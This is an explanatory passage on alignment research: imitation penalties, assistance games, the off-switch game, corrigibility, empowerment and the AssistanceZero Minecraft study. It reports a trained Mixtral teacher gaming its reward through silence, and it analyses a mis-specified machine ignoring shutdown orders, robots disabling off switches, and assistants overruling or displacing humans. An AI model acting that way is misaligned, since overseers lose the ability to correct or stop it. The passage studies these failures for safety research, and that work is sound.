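Developers rely on the penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour to limit this kind of damage. Even if the reward is slightly wrong, an assistant that stays close to human behaviour should at least avoid doing anything extremely unlike what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this safeguard becomes less reliable as systems grow more capable, because the penalty measures distance from a model of people rather than from people themselves.

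Suppose an official would never shred an application. Limited records of the official's work can't rule out shredding, so an imitator trained on them might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a system is penalised for differing from the imitator, it can shred one application in 1,000 and receive no penalty, because it matches the imitator exactly. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the official, whose probability of shredding is zero.

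Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. For any pattern that fits the records, there is a second that is identical until something unprecedented happens, such as the first day without a single applicant, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records equally well, because that day has never come. The second pattern's program is only a little longer, since it just has to specify the event, the reward and a search for the best actions, so the ideal imitator must give it more than negligible weight.

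Once the event happens, a reinforcement learner can switch to the second pattern. If the second pattern's program is 20 bits longer than the first's, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth of the first pattern's weight, so the total penalty for switching is at most about 14. This penalty doesn't grow, however long the learner keeps behaving that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

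The argument assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. It also assumes a learner clever enough to find such a strategy, and an imitator that no real computer could run. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. A second copy of Mixtral played the student, and a copy without this training served as the imitator.

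They replaced the usual adjustable penalty with a fixed budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. A budget of 10 is enough for a system to reliably do something the imitator would do in about one conversation in 22,000. The trained teacher used most of its budget early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. After a few silent turns, silence was also likely under the imitator, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the budget-10 version 85% of the time and to the budget-20 version 89% of the time.

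Few human teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, so the budget did not limit the system to what people would do. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behaviour while using little of the budget. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether the strategies with the highest reward are simple in general. The silence seen in the experiment is also far from catastrophic.

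They propose using the help-seeking imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator assigns, and it asks for help when these accounts disagree too much. If one of the accounts is correct, the imitator assigns zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, so no budget allows such an action. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model. Even a perfect version would protect only against what the demonstrators never do. If the demonstrator were the bribe-taking official, taking bribes would still use little of the budget.

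### What demonstrations and judgements reveal

A demonstration shows what a person does given their abilities, salary and temptations, while a judgement shows what they approve of when somebody else acts. The record of a Go player's game includes the losing move, but the player may be able to pick out a better one afterwards. Judgements can therefore correct mistakes that people recognise when they see them. They can also help with weakness of will, since a smoker comparing two recorded days may prefer the one without cigarettes, though perhaps not during a craving. They don't protect against a malicious person, who will choose the crueller of two letters.

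Judgements also leave out information that demonstrations contain. A rater who sees a demand for $50 and a demand for $100 will probably choose the first, and the reward model learns only that the smaller bribe is better. If the official says that bribery is wrong, a reward model can learn to score it low, but it learns nothing about the child or the university fees, while the official's conduct before and after the scholarship was evidence about them. A machine trained only on the judgement would stop asking for bribes but have no reason to look for a scholarship.

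Interpreting either demonstrations or comparisons requires a model of the person who provided them. The formula for comparisons treats raters' errors as random, so it can't distinguish a rater who is always misled by a confident tone from one who values confidence for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating aims from irrationality therefore applies to raters as well as demonstrators. Christiano and colleagues observed that their method could be seen as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

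## Assistance games, or serving a person's aims without copying the person

In a full assistance game, the person can act, explain, correct and answer questions as well as state preferences, and the machine learns from all of this while it works. The person's reward function, which the machine is not given at the start, determines how good or bad the machine's actions are.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, usually called CIRL after the paper's title, is the simplest kind of assistance game, with one person and one machine.

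### The rules of the game

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The situation, which both players see | Which applications are waiting |
| *a*ᴴ | The human's action | Issuing a permit, asking for a bribe, answering a question |
| *a*ᴹ | The machine's action | Sorting files, looking for scholarships, asking a question |
| *T* | The probability of each next situation, given both actions | How likely a scholarship application is to succeed |
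| θ | What the human cares about, which only the human sees | How much the official values schooling compared with money |
| *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴹ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | How good the result is for the official |
| *P*₀ | The starting probabilities of each situation and each θ, which both players know | An even chance of either motive |
| γ | How much later rewards count compared with earlier ones | How much next year's fees matter today |

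The game starts with a randomly chosen situation and value of θ. At each step, both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, but the machine can't see how large the reward is. Both try to maximise the total reward.

Because the two players have the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, so designers don't have to program either as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. The robot learns more if the person explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and says what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot should also ask what the button with the steam symbol is for if the answer is likely to be worth the time.

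Another of their examples shows how much teaching can be worth. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person were working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would take two staples to mean that the person prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.02, but the robot then concludes that both kinds matter equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

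In a simulated navigation task tested with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot also did better after demonstrations of this kind. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both good areas.

### Planning for a fixed human

The game becomes simpler for the machine if the human's policy is fixed, so that each θ comes with a known probability of each human action. Only the machine then has decisions to make. The human is part of its surroundings, and θ is a hidden fact about them. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which means planning when some of the situation is out of sight. After each human action, the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

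P(θ | *s*, *a*ᴴ) ∝ P(θ) × πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ),

and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of anything it might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the machine's best reply to one particular fixed human, who acts as though no machine were there.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, in which the machine needs to remember only the current situation and its current beliefs about θ. But the best pair of policies assumes the two players can agree on a plan in advance, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program a person to follow one.

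### Using actions as evidence

A behaviour clone learns a policy like πᴴ in the updating formula and draws its own actions from it. A machine in an assistance game uses πᴴ only to judge how well each θ explains what the person did. If the official asks for a bribe, a clone becomes more likely to ask for one, while the assistant becomes more confident that the official needs or wants money.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the CIRL paper, gave an example on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI. After watching someone get up, wash and fetch a coffee, a robot that plays an assistance game makes the coffee the next morning while the person is washing.

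The assistant can therefore do things that no human in its records ever did, and avoid things that all of them did. Suppose all the clerks in an office backdate forms because the post arrives after the deadline. A clone will backdate forms too, however many clerks the engineers record. An assistant could infer that the clerks want to meet the deadline, and arrange for the post to come earlier. But it might just as well infer that they like backdating forms, because the same behaviour can fit different aims. Inverse reinforcement learning has this problem too, and the assistance game doesn't solve it.

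### The official's assistant

Suppose the bribe-taking official gets an assistant of this kind. It can collect bribes for the official, apply for a scholarship for the child, or first ask what the official wants. It assigns equal probability to two possible aims, schooling for the child and money for its own sake.

The following numbers are invented. The bribes are worth 50 to the official under either motive, less 10 for the risk of getting caught. A scholarship is worth 60 to an official who wants schooling and −10 to one who only wants money, because the paperwork is a nuisance. Asking subtracts 2, and the assistant then does whatever is best given the answer. The last column also counts the applicants, who lose 60 if the assistant collects bribes.

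| Assistant's plan | Official wants schooling | Official wants money | Average for the official | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect bribes | 40 | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| Apply for the scholarship | 60 | −10 | 25 | 25 |
| Ask first | 58 | 38 | 48 | 28 |

If the reward counts only the official's interests, the assistant asks what the official wants. It applies for the scholarship if the answer is "schooling", as Russell hoped, but starts collecting bribes if the answer is "money". If the child doesn't qualify for any scholarship, collecting bribes is the best plan under both motives, so the assistant has no reason to ask. It never copies the official, and it may well collect more than the official did, because it can work out who will pay.

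If the reward counts the applicants' losses, the assistant never collects bribes. It still asks first, but does nothing if the official only wants money. Russell's reassurance about the passport official therefore depends on including other people's interests in the reward. Without them, the assistant's uncertainty about the official's motive, careful inference and willingness to ask are not enough.

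Counting the applicants also breaks the CIRL game's rule that the official and the assistant have the same reward. An official who wants money could now gain by telling the assistant that the bribes are lawful fees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version of the game for several people with competing aims, but leave it to later research.

### The off-switch game

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants also has a reason to let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a one-round assistance game. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once represents every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

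In Russell's version, retold in Quanta Magazine, a robot called Robbie is considering booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie believes the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it is worth +10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie defers to Harriet and she knows what she wants, the booking goes ahead only when its value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and the value then averages 30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because Harriet prevents the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance and an average loss of 20.

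Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability that it is bad is tiny.

The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If the robot treats being switched off as unrelated to what it is doing, like a lightning strike, it gains nothing by waiting. A robot that already knows the value of its action has nothing to learn from the human, and will wait only if the human never makes a mistake.

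The gain shrinks as the human makes more mistakes or as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, Robbie expects the room to be worth 10 on average in every row, and Harriet's mistakes are equally likely whatever the room is worth to her.

| Robbie's range for the room's value | Booking at once | Deferring, Harriet never wrong | Deferring, Harriet wrong 20% of the time | Error rate above which Robbie stops deferring |
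|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 12.8 | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 8.75 | 10% |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from deferring = σ² × (sensitivity of the human) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot).

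Sensitivity is how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with the action's true value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. Lightning has zero sensitivity, so only the loss remains. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the loss grows with how good or bad the robot expects the action to be.

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But the same calculation would also let a machine overrule an adult whose judgement it underestimates.

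The switch also protects only the person whose reward the machine serves. If the official's assistant proposes to collect bribes and the official holds the switch, the official will let it go ahead, and the applicants who would want to stop it have no way to turn it off.

### Mistakes in the machine's own model

Critics worry most about the proofs' assumption that the machine's starting beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines whether a machine remains "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, if a programmer makes a mistake.

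In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmer wrote a plus sign instead of the minus. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. The error occurs together with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the machine then causes a loss of 50. Those cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and the remaining 95% can add at most 1.9, so on average the human would be better off without the machine.

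An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine assigns a value of at least 2 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down, so it ignores an order to stop. If engineers hard-code it to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 0.9 on average. But the danger returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that people should be able to rely on one small, verified part of the system to shut it down, without needing all of the system's beliefs to be right.

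The example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which applies only if the machine's beliefs are correct. But people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong, including when the machine's beliefs are wrong.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described later experiments that partly support Carey. In each round, a person told a machine which of ten actions to take, and the machine could obey or choose for itself. A machine that weighed each order did better than one that always obeyed, as long as it took into account everything the person cared about. Irrelevant considerations did little harm, because the machine gradually learned to ignore them. When it lacked some considerations that mattered, it could become confidently wrong and sometimes disobeyed in the first round.

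Suppose the official's assistant has no notion of friendship. If the official tells it not to charge an old friend, the order will look like a mistake to it. After several such orders, the assistant might conclude that the official has poor judgement and start to ignore instructions. Hadfield-Menell proposes that a machine should weigh up orders only where its designers have good reason to think they accounted for what matters, as they perhaps have with driving. Elsewhere it should obey, at least for a long initial period.

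Even correct values don't guarantee that a machine will shut down when it should. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL machine will do so if four conditions hold. One is that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily, and another is that the machine knows everything the human has observed. The latter fails when, for example, an official has just had a phone call that the assistant didn't hear.

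Some researchers prefer not to derive obedience from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine separate values for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working and telling the truth, so its obedience doesn't depend on how rational the human is. The paper also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an assistant that stops whenever the official tells it to could still collect bribes the rest of the time.

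### Whether the uncertainty lasts

A machine becomes less uncertain about a person's aims as it learns them. After a thousand hotel bookings, Robbie may have narrowed its range to between +5 and +15, and then even a 1% chance that Harriet makes a mistake is enough to stop it deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A machine may therefore become less likely to defer as people come to depend on it.

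Hadfield-Menell's main reply is that a machine that has become correctly certain of what a person wants doesn't need an off switch, because it will do what the person wants anyway. People's preferences also change, so a machine that allows for this will never be completely certain. It takes effort for people to think about what they want, so even the best solution to the game may leave some of their preferences undiscovered.

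The reply about changing preferences is the most useful, because designers can build in the assumption that preferences change. The first reply is less reassuring, because a machine makes the same calculation whether it is rightly or wrongly certain. Making the machine permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem. In the off-switch simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss of helpfulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

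The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide whether to act. For instance, Robbie could read Harriet's old emails about hotels. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats access to other sources as a separate condition, so deference depends on how uncertain the machine is, how sensible the human's choices are, and what else the machine can find out.

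*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. A machine that is unsure which reward function a person has still assumes that the person has one. If some of a person's values can't be traded off against each other, there may be no such function. The CIRL game also assumes that θ is fixed and that the human knows it from the start. Hadfield-Menell accepts that this can be unrealistic, and has worked on a version in which the person learns θ by trying things, like a child who has never tasted tea or coffee.

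### Making the game small enough to solve

To plan in an assistance game, a machine must consider how each action might change its beliefs and how the person might respond, many steps ahead. Most practical tasks are too complex to solve exactly, so systems such as AssistanceZero, which plays an assistance game in Minecraft, use approximations. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that the methods then available for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough for machines capable enough to be dangerous.

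*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a machine can solve exactly and quickly. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants shape A, but the robot initially gives that goal a probability of only 0.2.

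The person puts a block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wants A will always do this, and that someone who wants B will do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it still thinks B more likely, and puts its own block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have been sure of B. The person therefore can't get shape A with either move. Making the robot assume a more rational human doesn't help, because both moves are perfectly rational for someone who wants B.

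The remedy is a robot that expects the person to take its reactions into account. Someone who wants B should put the first block on top, because that makes the goal clear to the robot. So a block at the side must mean the person wants A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this after one move, however unlikely it thought A was at the start. Signalling B this way also takes no extra effort, since someone who wants B can place the two blocks in either order.

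The method works when every goal has its own free signal. Checking for this and finding the signals takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is about as fast as planning when the robot already knows the goal.

The solution relies on the person knowing the code. Someone who wants B but absent-mindedly puts the first block at the side will get A, whereas the ordinary robot would have built B. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point on AXRP, saying that people can convey far more about their goals through an agreed code than through ordinary demonstrations, but that a machine that misreads the code may do arbitrarily badly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. They tested the method only in calculations with a model of a person. They also use "corrigible"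 to mean that the person can steer the robot to any goal, which would include a swindler's.

### Helping without inferring aims

Other methods try to increase the person's empowerment instead of learning what the person wants. Empowerment is a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls several doors. If the robot guesses where a person is going, it may open the wrong one. A robot that tries to increase empowerment opens the doors that lead to new places, and ignores one that is too small for the person and one that leads somewhere the person can already reach.

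In the simplest case, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about. Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person had to reach a goal and an assistant could move heavy blocks out of the way. The table shows the results when blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
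|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information about the goal. The empowerment method was slower but never got stuck this way. In another test, real people landed a simulated spacecraft more successfully with help from a simplified version of the empowerment method.

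*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to more complicated tasks. It measures the person's influence as the average of

log [P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*ᴴ) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*)],

where *s*⁺ is a later situation. This is zero if the person's action makes no difference to what happens later. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, teams with this assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random. An assistant that does worse than chance is a weak rival, and the "human" in these tests was a behaviour clone. The paper also proves that empowerment helps people to get what they want, but only on the assumption that their possible goals are spread evenly over every situation. In a real kitchen, few people are as likely to want a burnt dinner as a cooked one.

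An empowering assistant doesn't copy people, and it can't mistake their motives because it doesn't infer them. But it can work against people who want fewer options. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. Similarly, an assistant that counted only options would unlock the kitchen for someone who had locked it to avoid eating at midnight.

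The paper warns that developers must also choose whom to empower. An official who can refuse any permit has a lot of influence over what happens next, and an assistant that served only the official would try to protect that power. If it empowered the applicants instead, it would have a reason to help them get their permits without paying.

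## An imitator and an assistance-game agent compared in Minecraft

Most of the assistance games that researchers had solved by 2025 had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, (2025) took on a much larger one. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes, and compared the resulting agent with imitators doing the same job.

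### The building game

A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house laid over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions.

The plans come from *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which released recordings of players building 2,586 houses. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing that was not used to train the assistants. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, too many to list, but some are much more likely than others because houses have walls and roofs.

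The plan is this game's θ, the thing only the human knows. The reward for an action is the progress it makes towards the finished house:

*R* = *d*(before, θ) − *d*(after, θ),

where *d* is the smallest number of blocks that the players still have to place or break. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant thinks an action is right with probability *p*, the action is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it is worth taking for its own sake only when *p* is above one half. Digging out the ground inside an outline passes this test early on. Adding the final decorations requires much more knowledge of the plan.

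### Three assistants from eighteen recordings

All the training started from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. They built alone in half of them, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan or being able to talk to them.

The first imitator predicts what the builder will do next. To get enough data, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a behaviour clone of the builders and recorded it in 10,000 building sessions. They then deleted the plans from the recordings and trained a new network to predict the clone's actions. This assistant acts mostly when it is confident of the builder's next move. The researchers compare it to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

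They made the second imitator by fine-tuning this network to copy the experienced helper. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose imitator helped a simulated builder most. The two imitators correspond to the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning stages of a language model.

The third assistant learned by AssistanceZero, an algorithm that extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. AlphaZero plans by tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and focusing mostly on the promising ones. It can do this because it knows what position each move leads to and who has won. In the building game, the next position also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see.

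AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both. For every location, the network estimates the probability of each block type in the finished house. It also estimates how likely the person is to take each possible action next. The search picks an action for the assistant, draws a response for the person from these estimates, and averages the reward over the predicted plans. If the network gives an 80% probability that a location should hold stone, the average reward for placing stone there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The search continues until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates how much reward is still to come. After 100 simulations during training, or 20 in the tests, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

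Posing the problem as an assistance game was not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn prediction and action together. With the same simulated builder, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Early in training, most of the blocks PPO placed were wrong, so it learned to do very little. It reached 7% only when the researchers rewarded it solely for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant may earn more by stopping the person from working and doing the work itself.

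### Choosing a simulated builder

The AssistanceZero agent trained for about eight million time steps, far more than volunteers could play, so it needed a model of human behaviour to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, and the table shows four of them next to real people. Prediction error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the next action of a real person building alone.

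| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone plus planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximisers build much faster than people but predict them badly. The clone predicts people best, but its small errors compound and it falls behind. The piKL method searches for actions that earn a high reward while staying close to what the clone would do, and it comes close to people on both measures.

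The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and then paired it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with piKL builders did best. An assistant trained on the assumption that people are nearly perfect misinterprets those who aren't, the error that theorists of inverse reinforcement learning had warned about. The researchers used a piKL builder for the main comparison.

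### Results with simulated and real people

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Copies the expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

The assistance-game agent saved the simulated builder 27% of its actions, and the imitators saved it about 2%. The difference in how much of the house got finished was within the margin of error. The agent had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same builder that the researchers used to score it.

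The study with real people removed that advantage. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with the AssistanceZero agent and with an experienced human player. Nobody told them which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, the agent's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the agent than alone. The sample is small, but the 90% confidence intervals for the agent and the imitator, which extend 0.3 and 0.4 either side of the averages, are far from overlapping.

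### A wall one block too tall

Participants were most impressed by how the agent responded to corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a session in which the agent built the stone walls one block too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the agent helped break the rest.

Some invented numbers show why one broken block can be enough. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to walls four blocks high and 0.3 to walls three blocks high. A person who wants four would break a top block only by accident, say with a probability of 0.01, while a person who wants three would do it at that moment with a probability of 0.2. After seeing the block break, the probability of the lower wall is

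(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9,

and every block in the top row now probably has to go. The network doesn't carry out this sum explicitly, but training rewards it for predictions that come close to the answer.

A good enough imitator could learn to do the same, since someone who breaks one block of a wall that is too tall usually breaks the next one too. But in the 10,000 sessions that trained the imitators, a clone built alone, so it had no helper's mistakes to correct. The fine-tuned imitator's training data could have included such corrections only in the nine sessions with a human helper.

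### How fair the comparison was

Nine sessions is very little data for learning a helper's job, and a company that fine-tunes a language model may have thousands of times more. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well imitation works when examples are plentiful. It tells us more about what developers can do with few examples, because all three assistants were developed from the same 18 recordings, and practice with a simulated person made much better use of them than copying did.

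Unlike the imitators, the AssistanceZero agent also received a score for every block, so some of its lead may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the assistance game. A full version of preference-based training would have helped to separate the two effects, but Laidlaw and colleagues left it out. They explain that people would have had to compare single actions. More than half of these are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuned language models often do nearly as well without preference training. This is only partly reassuring, because InstructGPT's raters clearly preferred the version with preference training.

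The winning system also uses imitation, since its piKL builder contains a behaviour clone, but the clone only simulates the person. If the recorded builders had tended to put windows in the wrong place, the clone would have too, and the agent could have learned to treat a badly placed window as a clue to where the person wanted one.

It could learn this because the researchers gave each builder a plan and showed the network that plan during training. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling aims from irrationality doesn't arise when the aims are written down, but it would arise with the permit official, whose aims nobody has recorded.

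Nobody in the study behaved badly. The builders wanted harmless houses and the expert helper was trying to help, so the ratings measure helpfulness but don't directly measure resistance to bad examples. Researchers could test that with a small change to the experiment, by recording a helper who quietly removes a block whenever the builder looks away and then retraining both kinds of assistant. The fine-tuned imitator should learn the habit if it is common enough. The assistance-game agent should not, because it never copies the helper and loses a point for every good block it removes.

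### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less to gain from fooling the user, because the judge would check the result against the real task.

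Later research has tried parts of this plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms with guarantees, but for a more abstract game played over many rounds. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues point out that existing methods for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. They instead have a language model propose several things the user might mean and weigh each by how well it fits the conversation, much as *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) did. Their system, REVOIR, then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble.

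In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR could draw on examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied about 50%. In a separate question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Language models played the users in both tests.

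*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repeating the comparison between training methods. A simulated shopper has one of 15 products in mind and describes it vaguely, and the assistant has to work out which one it is. A small model picked the right product 15.2% of the time before training, 19.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 23.6% after reinforcement learning. The order is the same as in Minecraft, but each figure has a standard error of up to 2.4 points, so reinforcement learning's lead over supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance.

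In an easier version with five target products, people playing the assistant succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best of 14 models. When the models read the people's conversations instead of conducting their own, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so people did better because of the questions they asked. Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning, and stronger models have come out since.

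The choice of human model also matters in conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people judge them. Training with a language model told to act like a user brought no real improvement, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. That rose to 58% when the simulator had been fine-tuned on real users' messages. As in Minecraft, copying people produced a better partner to train with, one that exposed the assistant to the vagueness and impatience of real users.

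*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that falls between the two approaches. It learns by copying programs, but only up to the point where the next piece of code becomes hard to predict. There it stops and leaves the decision to the programmer. With a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an ordinary imitator. In a study with 18 real programmers, 78% preferred it, although the comparison was with an untrained model rather than an imitator. Stopping early keeps the assistant from guessing at a person's aims, but it does not filter out bad habits. If most programmers leave the same security hole in their code, the hole is easy to predict, so the assistant would reproduce it.

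## When the person being helped wants to do harm

The agent in the Minecraft study helped people who wanted to build houses. The same kind of agent could infer just as quickly that someone wanted to wall up a neighbour's door, and be just as useful in doing it. The mathematics of inferring people's goals doesn't require those goals to be good, so an agent that never imitates cruel people may still help them do harm.

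### Harm as a means and harm as an end

The permit official does not want the applicants to suffer, so a scholarship can replace the bribes. But someone who wants a former partner to live in fear wants the harm itself, and will not accept a substitute that leaves the partner calm. A machine could in principle tell the two cases apart by offering another way to achieve the supposed aim and seeing whether the person takes it.

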